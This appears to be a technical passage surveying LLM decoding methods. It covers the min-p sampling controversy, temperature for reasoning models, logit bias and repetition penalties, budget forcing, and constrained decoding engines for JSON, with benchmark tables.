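Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, presented min-p as a way to raise the temperature for creative writing without losing coherence. The paper became one of the highest-rated submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and reported that min-p beat other rules on benchmarks and with human readers. These are its accuracy figures for Mistral 7B, a small open model, on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics):

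| Temperature | GPQA, top-p | GPQA, min-p | GSM8K, top-p | GSM8K, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.0% | 29.2% | 36.1% | 35.2% |
| 1.0 | 25.0% | 25.9% | 27.7% | 30.9% |
| 1.5 | 24.8% | 28.1% | 0.7% | 18.4% |
| 2.0 | 6.5% | 26.3% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| 3.0 | 0.5% | 24.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At high temperatures, min-p scores much higher than the other rule. But both rules do best at 0.7, where the differences between them are within the margin of error. GPQA has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. Min-p scores about the same at a temperature of 3, where the model can still name an option but shows no visible knowledge of science.

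The criticism came from a group that had tried to improve on min-p. Schaeffer (2025) recounts in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* that a doctoral student spent three months on the attempt and concluded that selective reporting could make any sampler appear better than the others. The group then reviewed the evidence.

In the original human study, 54 participants rated stories for quality and diversity. The paper described a comparison between min-p and top-p, but a third of the scores in the posted data were for unmodified sampling. Those scores were added to the paper after the group pointed this out. The paper's claim that min-p scored higher "across all settings" rested on a single test that pooled every condition. Half of those conditions set top-p to 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding because it keeps only the most likely token whenever that token's probability is at least 10%. Participants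 gave the resulting stories about 2 out of 10 for diversity.

Leaving those conditions out and testing each remaining one separately gives 12 comparisons, covering two measures, three temperatures and two alternatives to min-p. Schaeffer (2026), in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, reports that min-p was significantly better in five of them at the 5% level, and in one after correcting for the number of tests. The study is also limited because everyone rated the same three stories per condition. The scores therefore describe those stories more than the sampler, and adding readers would not have fixed this.

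The group ran the GSM8K benchmark on nine models at two stages of training, with four samplers, 31 temperatures, six settings per sampler and three random seeds. This took about 6,000 hours on A100 chips. They compared the best score each sampler reached after the same number of attempts. Schaeffer reports little difference for 15 of the 18 models and an advantage for top-p on the other three. When the min-p team objected to the prompt format, the group reran the tests with the standard one. The results were nearly identical, except that min-p now had an advantage on two Gemma 2 models.

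The critics also found that the creative-writing test, in which a language model judges the stories, was run with about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p and ten times as many as for plain temperature sampling. The paper had also cited min-p's use in 54,000 GitHub repositories as support. That figure came from a text search full of false matches and was withdrawn after reviewers had praised it.

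Nguyen and colleagues replied mainly by revising the paper. They defend comparisons at fixed temperatures by arguing that users pick a temperature and stay with it, and they cite outside replications of the high-temperature results. They also ran a second human study with full-length stories, more experienced raters and instructions to penalise incoherence. They report that raters in the first study gave 7 or 8 out of 10 to plainly broken text, which weakens that study as evidence for either side.

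The second study also switched from Hugging Face's Transformers library to vLLM. Nguyen and colleagues say in an appendix that Transformers applies temperature after truncation, which hides the differences between rules. But their main text describes min-p in Transformers as following temperature, so it is unclear which order the first study used. The order matters far more with a long tail than it did with five tokens alone. Top-p at 0.9 keeps only A, B and C if it runs before a temperature of 2 is applied, but it keeps about 44,700 tail tokens if it runs afterwards.

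| Second study: quality / diversity out of 10 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified logits, temperature only | 7.43 / 6.70 | 1.03 / 1.07 | 1.03 / 1.07 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 6.67 / 6.23 | 7.37 / 6.97 | 1.23 / 1.27 |
| Min-p, m = 0.1 | 7.57 / 6.97 | 7.50 / 7.10 | 5.80 / 5.90 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 7.20 / 6.53 | 1.37 / 1.37 | 1.03 / 1.07 |
| Min-p, m = 0.05 | 7.33 / 6.63 | 6.03 / 7.80 | 1.27 / 1.30 |

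Min-p clearly holds up better as temperature rises. But its best result at T = 2 is close to that of plain sampling at T = 1, given standard errors of about 0.3. Schaeffer adds that the 7.80 should be 5.80 according to the posted data. The diversity column has a more basic problem, because this study showed readers one story per setting, so they could judge whether that story was inventive but not how much a sampler's stories differ.

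The two sides partly answer different questions. If the temperature has to be high, min-p is a better safeguard than top-p, and both the arithmetic and the second study support that. Schaeffer dismisses such temperatures as ones no practitioner would choose, but Nguyen and colleagues cite a project that used a temperature of 1.5 with min-p to generate varied training data for agents. If the operator can also choose the temperature, the evidence doesn't show that min-p gives better text. At a fixed temperature, min-p only removes unlikely tokens, so any gain in variety has to come from the higher temperature it makes tolerable.

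In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that 81% of pairs of replies were still very similar with min-p on, and concluded that the remedy for uniform output lies in training. Schaeffer objects that min-p, the sampler they tested, was never shown to add diversity. The objection is fair, and it leaves open whether other changes to sampling would help.

The dispute now includes p-less sampling, a rule without adjustable settings that Tan and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026. Schaeffer points to one of the Tan group's own tests on GSM8K, where p-less scored 0.267 and a well-chosen top-p scored 0.264. Schaeffer also reports that conferences have rejected the min-p critique by Schaeffer's group several times, and that ICML 2026 referred it for an ethics review.

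### Temperature for reasoning models

The usual advice has been to lower the temperature for mathematics and raise it for stories. Results for older models support lowering it for mathematics. Nguyen and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B solves 84.9% of GSM8K problems with greedy decoding, 75.2% with unmodified sampling at T = 1 and 10.4% at T = 1.5.

The advice can be the opposite for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. In its Gemini 3 guide, Google strongly recommends keeping the default temperature of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex math or reasoning tasks. The guide gives no measurements, so it is better evidence of how Google tuned the model than of how large the effect is.

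The warning fits what Holtzman and colleagues found about repetition. A low temperature makes loops harder to leave, and a long chain of reasoning offers more chances to enter one. It is plausible, but not established, that training adds to the problem. If reinforcement learning used samples drawn at T = 1, the model learned to recover from the kinds of tokens that T = 1 produces, and a much lower temperature produces text less like what it saw in training.

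Truncation may still be useful. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed versions of open models, recommends a min-p of 0.05 for its release of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, particularly the version compressed to about 1.58 bits per weight, to avoid sampling very unlikely tokens. Compression that severe can distort the logits, so the setting may not suit the full model. For any reasoning model, the developer's recommended setting is the sensible baseline, and an operator should change it only when measurements support the change.

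### Looking beyond the next token

All the rules so far judge a token by its probability now, not by what it leads to. Ahmed and Singh try to correct this with EPIC, which multiplies each token's probability by a factor that depends on the entropy of the text likely to follow:

q(v) ∝ p(v) · exp(−α H(v))

The program subtracts αH(v) from the logit of each candidate token v, where H(v) is the expected entropy of the next k tokens if the model picks v. Suppose that α is 0.5, that tokens A and B have logits of 4 and 3, and that H is 5 after A and 3 after B. Both logits fall to 1.5, so the two tokens become equally likely. The program fits α in advance on sample text, so that the model's average uncertainty about its own output matches its uncertainty about real text. Even if a model is accurate at each step, these two uncertainties can drift apart over a long passage.

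Calculating H for every token in the vocabulary would require a separate lookahead for each one. To avoid this, EPIC adds random noise to the logits so that the token with the highest total is an exact sample. It then uses upper and lower bounds on H to rule out tokens that cannot have the highest total, so it only has to evaluate the few that remain.

Ahmed and Singh report that EPIC beat top-k, top-p and min-p on creative writing, summarisation and GSM8K. A language model judged the writing, so the tuning behind this result needs the same scrutiny as min-p's. They also say EPIC makes both repetitive and chaotic continuations less likely, but with a fixed α, the factor in the formula either only rises or only falls as H increases. EPIC can therefore correct a model that is too chaotic on average or one that is too repetitive, but it can't penalise both extremes at the same step.

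### A procedure for choosing settings

Some providers no longer let operators change the temperature and truncation settings. An operator who can change them should first find out the order in which the server applies them and which are on by default. The baselines should include the developer's recommended settings and temperature-only sampling. On GPT-2 at T = 1, temperature-only sampling was clearly worse than truncation, but in Schaeffer's sweep it did about as well as truncation on mathematics once its temperature had been tuned.

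Each rule should then get the same number of trials, with temperature counted as one of the things to tune, because extra trials inflate a rule's best score. In the creative-writing test that Nguyen and colleagues used, about 700 stories gave a 95% margin of error of 3.7 points, or a standard error of about 1.9. If ten settings are equally good and their errors are independent, the top-scoring one will appear about 2.9 points better than it is, on average. A rule tried at only one setting doesn't get this advantage. Choosing the winner on one set of prompts and measuring it again on fresh ones removes it.

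Comparing settings also requires several random seeds. The best entry in that test, min-p at 0.1 with a temperature of 1.5, won 56.5% of its comparisons. The same settings with another seed won 52.9%, a result barely distinguishable from those of several other entries. Because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, a margin of error of one percentage point would require nearly 10,000 stories.

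Quality and diversity should be measured on the same runs, because either is easy to improve alone. Greedy decoding produces safe text with no variety, while a high temperature produces varied text that makes little sense. For every setting, the operator should draw several replies to each prompt, score each for quality, measure how much they differ, and plot quality against diversity. One rule is better than another only if it gives higher quality at the same diversity, or more diversity at the same quality. If a single number is necessary, one option is HUSE, which measures how well a classifier can tell model text from human text, given the model's probabilities and human ratings. A score of 1 means that the classifier can't tell them apart. However, HUSE handles truncation badly. Top-k and top-p scored close to zero until Holtzman and colleagues mixed 10% of the unmodified distribution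 back in, so the 0.97 reported for top-p applies to that mixture.

For tasks with one correct answer, accuracy can replace the quality score, and diversity matters only if the system draws several answers and selects among them. Safety results at one setting may not hold at another, so safety tests should use the settings that users will get. If the tuned rules score within the margin of error of each other, as they did for most models in the GSM8K sweep, the simplest is the best choice because it leaves fewer settings to recheck when the model or server changes.

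## Raising or lowering chosen tokens

Temperature and truncation use only tokens' scores, so they can't favour "saucepan" over "pot" or stop a reply from ending too early. To do either, an operator has to edit the logits of particular tokens. The edits in this section need only a fixed list, the text so far or a table of word counts, not a second model.

### Logit bias and word bans

The simplest edit adds a number b(v) to the logit of token v:

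z′(v) = z(v) + b(v)

Adding a bias b to a token's logit multiplies its probability relative to that of any other token by eᵇ. In the example with logits 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, token E has a probability of 1.2%. A bias of 1 raises it to 3.1%, a bias of 5 to 63.6% and a bias of 10 to 99.6%. In an earlier version of its help page on logit bias, OpenAI described the same pattern for the word "microwave" in recipes. A bias of 1 often had no visible effect, 5 worked, and 10 made the word appear too often.

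OpenAI's API accepts biases from −100 to 100, and −100 in practice removes a token. Removing a word is harder, because a developer who wants to keep a model from continuing "Once upon a" with "time" has to ban the token both with and without its leading space. OpenAI now warns that even then the word can appear with different capitalisation or as a sequence of other tokens. Vocabularies contain fragments and single letters, so the four letters of "time" can be split in up to eight ways.

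Banning a token makes these other spellings more likely. Suppose " time" has a probability of 95% and the fragment " t" has 0.1%. Removing " time" multiplies all other probabilities by 20, so " t" rises to 2%. If the sampler picks it, the text ends in "Once upon a t", and "ime" is an obvious continuation. Banning " t" as well would also block its use in harmless words. A program can instead block the last token of a spelling only when the earlier tokens are already in place, but it then needs an entry for every spelling. A ban on characters is more reliable, and a program can apply one with either a mask derived from a grammar or a stop string, which ends the reply. Banning a word still allows its synonyms, so this method can't prevent a model from discussing a subject.

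### Penalties on repetition

OpenAI's API offers two penalties that depend on c(v), the number of times the sampler has already picked token v:

z′(v) = z(v) − α_f · c(v) − α_p · [c(v) > 0]

The bracket equals 1 if the token has appeared and 0 if it hasn't. The presence penalty α_p is therefore subtracted only once, while the frequency penalty α_f is subtracted for each appearance. With both at 0.5, a token that has appeared three times has its logit lowered by 2.0. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide suggests values of about 0.1 to 1 and warns that raising them towards 2 can noticeably degrade the text.

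A stricter rule bans repeated n-grams, which are runs of n tokens. If x₁ to xₜ are the tokens so far, the rule is

z′(v) = −∞ if the run xₜ₋ₙ₊₂, …, xₜ, v has already appeared

With n = 3 and one token per word, "New York City" can appear only once in a text, because the rule forbids "City" after any later "New York", even if the model gives "City" a very high probability.

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, proposed the repetition penalty to get the accuracy of greedy decoding without its loops. Asked for the capital of Australia, a good model ranks Canberra first but leaves some probability for Melbourne and Sydney, so random draws add errors. Their method divides the logit of every token already generated by a factor θ:

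p(v) ∝ exp(z(v) / (T · θ)) if v has appeared, and exp(z(v) / T) otherwise

They recommend greedy decoding with θ at about 1.2. But dividing a negative logit raises it, so a repeated token at −1 moves up to −0.83. After a bug report in 2019, Hugging Face changed its Transformers library to the version now in common use:

z′(v) = z(v) / θ if z(v) ≥ 0, and z(v) · θ if z(v) < 0

### The arbitrary zero point

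This repair leaves a second flaw. Since softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, training has no reason to put zero in any particular place. The penalty nevertheless treats logits above and below zero differently. In the five-token example, suppose that only A has appeared and θ is 1.2:

| | A's logit | After the penalty | Change | A's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logits | 4 | 3.33 | −0.67 | 0.473 |
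| All logits lowered by 5 | −1 | −1.2 | −0.2 | 0.589 |

Without the penalty, A has a probability of 0.636 in both rows.

Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, measured the size of this effect. On five models of up to 7 billion parameters, Hollows ran greedy decoding with θ at 1.3, once with 5 added to all logits and once with 5 subtracted. Between 58% and 96% of the tokens differed between the two runs. Most of these differences follow from an early one, since two texts that diverge at the fifth token stay different afterwards. With a presence penalty, or with no penalty, none of the 40,000 tokens per model changed.

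The share of repeated tokens with positive logits also varies between real models. It was 17% for GPT-2 and 95% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, so the fact that a setting of 1.3 works on one model is little evidence that it will work on another. Hollows found the formula in Transformers, vLLM, llama.cpp and twelve other engines. One of them, Ollama, applies it by default with a setting of 1.1.

A program can avoid the flaw by applying the penalty to log-probabilities, which don't depend on the zero point. Each repeated token's probability p then becomes p^θ before rescaling. The Transformers library already does this in beam search but not in ordinary sampling, so the same setting has different effects in the two modes. The corrected penalty is weak against loops in which the repeated token is already very likely, because at θ = 1.3 a probability of 0.99 falls only to 0.987. Hollows found that on four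 of seven models, no θ up to 10 suppressed repetition as much as the usual formula does at 1.15.

### Code and data that have to repeat

JSON needs the same quotation marks, commas and braces again and again, and code needs the same indentation. A penalty can't distinguish these from a loop. Under greedy decoding, a repeated token with a positive logit z loses to an unpenalised runner-up when the gap between them is smaller than

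z · (1 − 1/θ)

For a closing brace with a logit of 20 and θ at 1.3, that limit is 4.6, so the brace can end up less likely than the alternative even if it was originally nearly 100 times as likely.

Hollows asked Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for JSON that fits 200 real-world schemas. The model produced valid output 97% of the time with no penalty, 95.5% at θ = 1.1 and 23% at 1.3. In llama.cpp, the rate at 1.3 was 29%, but 12% with the program's default, which penalises only tokens from the last 64 positions and so concentrates the penalty on recent punctuation. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the share the model solved fell from 59% without a penalty to 47% at 1.1.

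Hollows classifies presence and frequency penalties as immune to this corruption. That is reasonable for a presence penalty of 1, which can reorder two tokens only if their logits differ by less than 1. It is doubtful for frequency penalties, since a setting of 0.3 lowers a comma's logit by 15 after 50 uses. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025), in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, saw the effect in long mathematical reasoning. With a frequency penalty of 0.3 and greedy decoding, the model QwQ-32B repeated one token until the penalty stopped it from being chosen, then started repeating another.

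Their alternative borrows from file compression. It lowers the scores of tokens that appeared in the last 512 positions relative to those that didn't, with larger reductions for more recent tokens. The reduction is largest for a token that would extend an exact copy of an earlier passage. Unlike a frequency penalty, it doesn't grow with the number of times a token has appeared, so common words remain available in long texts. On two reasoning models, the method almost eliminated loops, even with greedy decoding, without changing accuracy. The ordinary repetition penalty still left loops in up to about 4% of replies at low temperatures. The tests covered science and mathematics questions, and Ginart and colleagues expect worse results when a user asks for repetition.

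When a model gets stuck repeating itself in code, it often repeats a structure with different names, which exact matching can miss. *Rethinking Repetition Problems of LLMs in Code Generation* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the programming language's grammar to detect this repetition, then lowers the probability of only the tokens that continue it. Without such a method, the safest setting for code and structured data is no repetition penalty.

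### Length control and budget forcing

A reply normally ends when the sampler picks the end token, so an operator can control length by editing that token's logit. To enforce a minimum length, the operator sets the logit to minus infinity for the first L steps. Adding a constant bias is gentler. If the end token had a probability of 1% at every step, replies would average 100 tokens, and a bias of −1 would lengthen them to about 270. In practice the probability is high only at natural stopping points, and a model that can't stop there has to keep writing after the text is finished.

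Reasoning models also produce a marker that ends their reasoning and begins the answer. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) control this marker with a method they call budget forcing. To shorten the reasoning, the program inserts the marker, optionally followed by "Final Answer:". To lengthen it, the program blocks the marker and appends the word "Wait". In their example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and starts to end its reasoning, but after "Wait" it recounts and finds three. A softer variant in *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) raises the marker's logit at about 95% of the budget and forces the marker only at the limit.

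For the experiments, Muennighoff and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Gemini model. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and MATH500 is a set of competition problems.

| Benchmark | Questions | Without budget forcing | With budget forcing | Extra correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 50.0% | 56.7% | 2 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 2 |
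| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 56.6% | 59.6% | 6 |

The AIME result drew the most attention, but it is a difference of two problems out of 30. For another comparison on the same problems, Muennighoff and colleagues calculated a 95% interval from −13 to +20 percentage points. They also report that the benefit levelled off after six extensions and that blocking the marker too many times caused loops.

Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, tested the effects of shortening and lengthening models' reasoning separately on AIME. Accuracy rose with the permitted length in every model whose length Wu could cap, including two with no training on long reasoning. The rise therefore mainly shows that cutting a model off early lowers its accuracy. Adding "Wait" twice to the reasoning of four other models raised accuracy by 0 to 3.3 points. After the second "Wait", 82% to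 98% of answers stayed the same, and some of the others switched back and forth between right and wrong.

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, found that accuracy rose and then fell as reasoning got longer. In one test, it went from 82.2% to 87.3% as average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then dropped to 70.3% at about 16,000. They argue that longer reasoning makes the model's answers more varied, which at first makes a correct answer more likely and later makes it less likely. Splitting 16,000 tokens among several independent attempts and taking a majority vote gave up to 22% higher accuracy than one long attempt. Muennighoff and colleagues had concluded the opposite, but they compared votes from the original Qwen model with long reasoning from their trained one, so the training may explain the difference.

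Most other tests are also discouraging. In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), forcing models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output to reason for 25,000 tokens instead of 17,000 lowered accuracy because the models reopened settled steps. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports little change for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and possible harm to a 70-billion-parameter one. But one model in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) improved with up to six extensions and dipped at eight. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaces "Wait" with a trained token, which gave larger gains than "Wait" where "Wait" already helped and no significant gain elsewhere.

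The case for forcing an early answer is much stronger. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, gave Qwen3.5-4B a limit of 4,000 tokens, which it nearly always reached before answering. Forcing an answer at that point raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points on AIME and 56.2 on GPQA, far more than guessing among its four options could. When they forced a version trained with a 4,000-token limit to continue, allowing up to 64,000 tokens, its AIME accuracy didn't change. An operator with a fixed token limit should therefore force an answer before the limit cuts the reply off, and should test whether "Wait" helps each model.

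### Biases derived from labelled text

A hand-written list of biases is enough for a few words but not for a quality such as politeness. Some methods compute the biases with another model, while SWAI (Statistical Writing style Aligned Inference) only counts tokens. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, start with texts that people have labelled, for example by reading level. For each token they compare its odds in the target class with its odds in all other classes, and divide by the uncertainty of that comparison:

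S(v) = [log odds(v in target) − log odds(v elsewhere)] / √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the token's counts in the two groups, with a small amount added for smoothing. A token that appears 30 times in 10,000 target tokens and 10 times in 20,000 other tokens scores about 4.9. With counts of 3 and 1, the ratio is the same but the score is only about 1.6, so rare tokens have less influence.

At each step, SWAI takes the model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores. This makes them about 4.5 times as likely relative to the rest, but it can't bring in a word that the model rates as very unlikely. An ordinary logit bias can't reproduce this, because the favoured tokens change at every step.

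| Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | Prompting | SWAI |
|---|---|---|
| Three reading levels | 37.1% | 84.5% |
| Polite, neutral or impolite | 56.7% | 77.2% |

Accuracy depends on the table of scores. When An and colleagues steered towards elementary text using the table for advanced text, accuracy at the elementary level fell from 91.7% to 9.5%.

The advantage over prompting is harder to interpret. The experiments used base models, which have no training in following instructions, and prompting for a reading level did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Prompting a chat model would be a much stronger baseline. The bias of 1.5 was also the best of four values on the reading-level test, where a bias of 1 gave 64.7%. GPT-4o judged the main results, and three human readers recognised the intended level less often than it did, in 63% to 78% of cases depending on the level.

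Steering also reduced fluency on the politeness task, where perplexity was 25.9, compared with 18.6 for prompting. When the goal was toxic text, SWAI succeeded only 38% of the time, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.55, compared with 0.59 for DExperts. The reported scores also don't measure whether a rewritten article keeps its meaning. In one elementary-level sample, the model generated a statement that rainforest does not exist only in Africa, followed by a statement that there are others "in other parts of Africa".

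## Forcing the output into a required format

A program that reads a model's reply as JSON needs the closing brace every time, and a logit bias can only make the brace more likely. Constrained decoding enforces the format by masking, at each step, every token that would make a valid reply impossible. Alternatively, the model can write freely and a program can extract the data or tool call afterwards, but this can fail if the text is malformed.

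### From a rule to a mask

The operator writes the required format as a regular expression, a grammar or a JSON schema, which lists an object's fields and their types. A compiler turns this rule into an automaton, a set of states joined by arrows, each labelled with characters. The automaton reads the text one character at a time and follows the matching arrow to the next state. If no arrow matches, the text breaks the rule. The text satisfies the rule if the automaton is in a state marked as accepting when the text ends.

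During generation, the engine tracks the automaton's current state. At each step, it masks any token whose characters the automaton can't read from that state, or that would leave no path to an accepting state. The sampler draws from the remaining tokens, and the automaton advances over the chosen token's characters. The engine allows the end token only when the automaton is in an accepting state.

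*Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023), the paper behind the Outlines library, illustrates this with a regular expression for decimal numbers and a vocabulary of "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the mask removes only "A". If the sampler picks ".2", the number has its decimal point, so only "42" and "1" remain. If it picks "1", everything except "A" stays available. Every part of the expression is optional, so it also matches a full stop on its own, and the mask would allow that output even though it isn't a number.

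JSON objects can contain other objects to any depth, and a fixed set of states can't record how many braces are still open. For such formats, engines use a pushdown automaton, which adds a stack. An opening brace puts an entry on the stack, and the matching closing brace takes it off.

### Tokens that cross grammar boundaries

Grammars describe characters and symbols, but the model generates tokens, whose boundaries don't always match those of the symbols. Suppose the output must be an object with one field, `city`, and no spaces. The grammar requires five symbols in order: an opening brace, the key `"city"`, a colon, a string and a closing brace. The vocabulary has ten tokens besides the end token: `{`, `}`, `"`, `:`, `{"`, `":"`, `"}`, `city`, `Paris` and `Hello`.

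| Text so far | Tokens that the mask permits | Token drawn |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{` and `{"` | `{"` |
| `{"` | `city` | `city` |
| `{"city` | `"` and `":"` | `":"` |
| `{"city":"` | All but `":"` and the end token | `Paris` |
| `{"city":"Paris` | All but `":"` and the end token | `"}` |
| `{"city":"Paris"}` | The end token | End |

*LLGuidance*, by Moskal, Nori and colleagues, gives an example in which Llama's tokenizer splits a short JSON object into 12 tokens. The first token, `{"`, spans two grammar symbols because it contains the opening brace and the first character of the key. The token `":"` spans three because it ends the key, supplies the colon and opens the string.

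A naive engine that tests tokens against one symbol at a time would reject the token `{"` and force the model to produce `{` and then `"`. The text is the same, but the token sequence is rare in the training data. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, which introduced the DOMINO method, calls tokens such as `{"` bridge tokens. It reports that ignoring them forced the model to produce low-probability tokens and lowered its accuracy on reasoning tasks.

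JSON Schema doesn't specify where spaces and line breaks may go, so each engine has its own rules. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) points out that the same schema can produce different outputs in different libraries, because spacing changes the tokens that the model processes.

### Making the mask cheap

Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and a direct implementation would test every one against the required format at each step. The CPU can do this while the GPU computes the logits, so the tests add almost no delay if they finish before the logits are ready. Moskal and colleagues put the time available at 0.1 to 10 milliseconds, depending on the model, the processor and the number of simultaneous requests.

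Outlines does the testing in advance. It stores a list of the permitted tokens for each state of the automaton, so finding the mask during generation takes a single lookup. The disadvantage is that preparing these lists takes longer as the number of states grows, and can take seconds for an ordinary schema.

A pushdown automaton has too many possible stacks to precompute the valid tokens for each one. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan et al., 2024) therefore splits the vocabulary in two. For most tokens, validity depends only on the position at the top of the stack, so the engine can store the answer in advance. The other tokens finish one grammar rule and continue into the surrounding one, so the engine has to check them against the rest of the stack during generation. After `"Paris`, for instance, the token `"}` is valid if the string is the last value in an object but not if it is an item in a list.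 With Llama 3.1 and a JSON grammar, only 1,134 tokens needed this check, and looking ahead to what can follow each rule cut the number to 120. These and other optimisations reduced the time per mask from 65.8 milliseconds to 0.018.

llguidance, the engine that Moskal and colleagues built at Microsoft, prepares very little in advance and makes the search itself fast. It arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same beginning share a branch. If the output must be a whole number, rejecting "a" also rejects "ab", "an", "and" and "ant". In their example, six checks settle twelve tokens. A simpler automaton handles words and strings, so the full grammar parser takes part in at most 1% of the token checks. The hardest masks for this method are those inside free text, where nearly everything is valid, and llguidance uses stored masks for most of these. Its makers report an average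 of about 50 microseconds per mask and 2 milliseconds to start. The documentation for version 1.7.5 of llguidance still gives the 50-microsecond figure.

Agents have made the preparation time more important, because each request can come with a different set of tools. In *XGrammar-2*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) drew 500 tools at random for each request. No two requests had the same complete grammar, but 95.6% of the smaller structures inside the grammars had appeared before. XGrammar-2 therefore stores masks for these structures, and computes many of the masks only when generation reaches those structures. It also compresses rules such as "between 1 and 1,000 items", which would otherwise need a state for every count. On a set of tool calls, preparation took about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than 1,000 for the original XGrammar. Generation was at most 6% slower than without constraints.

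Li and colleagues also measured about 250 microseconds per token for llguidance on one tool-calling format and more than 1,000 on another, far above the 50 its developers report. The grammars differ, so both results may be right. Operators should time an engine on the schemas their application will use.

### Which schemas the engines support

A fast engine is of little use if it can't handle the schema. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected 9,558 real-world schemas and tested six systems on most of them. They counted a schema as covered if the system accepted it and the output passed an independent validator. The table gives the percentage of schemas covered in three of their collections.

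| | Function calls | GitHub, 30–100 fields | GitHub, 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 90 | 38 | 13 |
| Guidance | 96 | 69 | 41 |
| llama.cpp | 95 | 57 | 39 |
| XGrammar | 93 | 52 | 28 |
| Outlines | 95 | 29 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 89 | 12 | 9 |

OpenAI's figures are low mostly because it rejected many schemas. It accepted only 9% of the largest schemas here, but its output complied with every one it accepted. XGrammar accepted 69% and complied with 28%, so a caller could send a schema, receive no error and still get invalid output. Outlines often hit the 40-second time limits. These rows aren't directly comparable, because the open engines constrained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model while OpenAI used its own model.

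The speed tests used Llama 3.1 8B. On the function calls, the median time per token was 15.4 milliseconds without constraints, about 30 with llama.cpp or Outlines, and 6.4 with Guidance. Guidance was faster than the unconstrained model because it skips steps where only one continuation is possible, as with `city` in the example above. Outlines also needed 3.5 seconds to prepare the schema.

These figures date from January 2025, and the engines have changed since. Moskal and colleagues report that by May, OpenAI had switched to llguidance, which improved its coverage.

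Picard's *Comparing the Quality of Structured Generation Engines*, a newer comparison, looks at individual masks. Picard ran three engines over 5,047 schemas and recorded each token on which they disagreed. The engine that had accepted the token then finished the text, and a validator checked the result. For example, if an engine allows a slash after `"2026` in a date field and produces `"2026/05/26"`, the slash was a mistake, because dates in JSON Schema need hyphens.

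| | Schemas it couldn't compile | Valid tokens blocked | Invalid tokens permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| dotjson | 403 | 0 | 0 |
| llguidance | 424 | 1,470,773 | 429 |
| XGrammar | 38 | 90,877 | 3,417,108 |

XGrammar's record is consistent with the earlier one, since it accepts nearly every schema but doesn't fully enforce many of them. A validator can catch the resulting errors, but it can't detect that a valid token was blocked, because the output still passes validation.

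The zeros need some caution, partly because Picard works for .txt, the company that makes both Outlines and dotjson. The method also can't find errors that all three engines share. The .txt team decided which disagreements were deliberate design choices and excluded them, 3.4 million for dotjson and up to 5.1 million for the others. The counts also give a very rare token the same weight as one the model was about to choose. Guidance's developers took part in JSONSchemaBench too, so in both comparisons the engine that did best had its own developers among the testers.

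### What a mask guarantees

If the engine implements the rule correctly, every completed reply satisfies it, but the reply can still be wrong. In the `city` example, the rule accepts "Hello" as well as "Paris". Willard and Louf asked GPT-2 Medium for Noam Chomsky's year of birth. Without constraints, the model produced a rambling reply about 1895. With an expression that permits only years from 1900 to 1999, it answered 1952, which has the right form but is 24 years too late.

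Much stronger models have the same problem. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models, and all of them produced acceptable JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. A rule can even cause false answers if it leaves the model no way to decline. For example, a grammar that permits only an address will yield one even when the source text contains none. The sample grammar from Moskal and colleagues avoids this by letting the model choose between an address and a refusal.

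The guarantee also doesn't cover unfinished replies. A mask ensures that some valid ending exists, but the model may not reach it before the length limit. Inside a string, almost any token is valid, so a model stuck in a loop can reach the limit without closing the string. Setting a maximum length for each string and list reduces this risk. The calling program should still check whether the reply ended normally or ran out of tokens.

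In *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints*, Ma, Lai and colleagues (2025) measured how often a mask intervenes. The task was to describe car software components in the structure required by AUTOSAR, an industry standard. In the 2026 version of the paper, Qwen3.5-9B attempted 20 cases three times each, always with the complete schema in the prompt. All outputs were readable JSON. With the prompt alone, 45 of 60 outputs had the required structure, and with constrained decoding, all 60 did. The failures included lists written as single objects and references nested at the wrong level.

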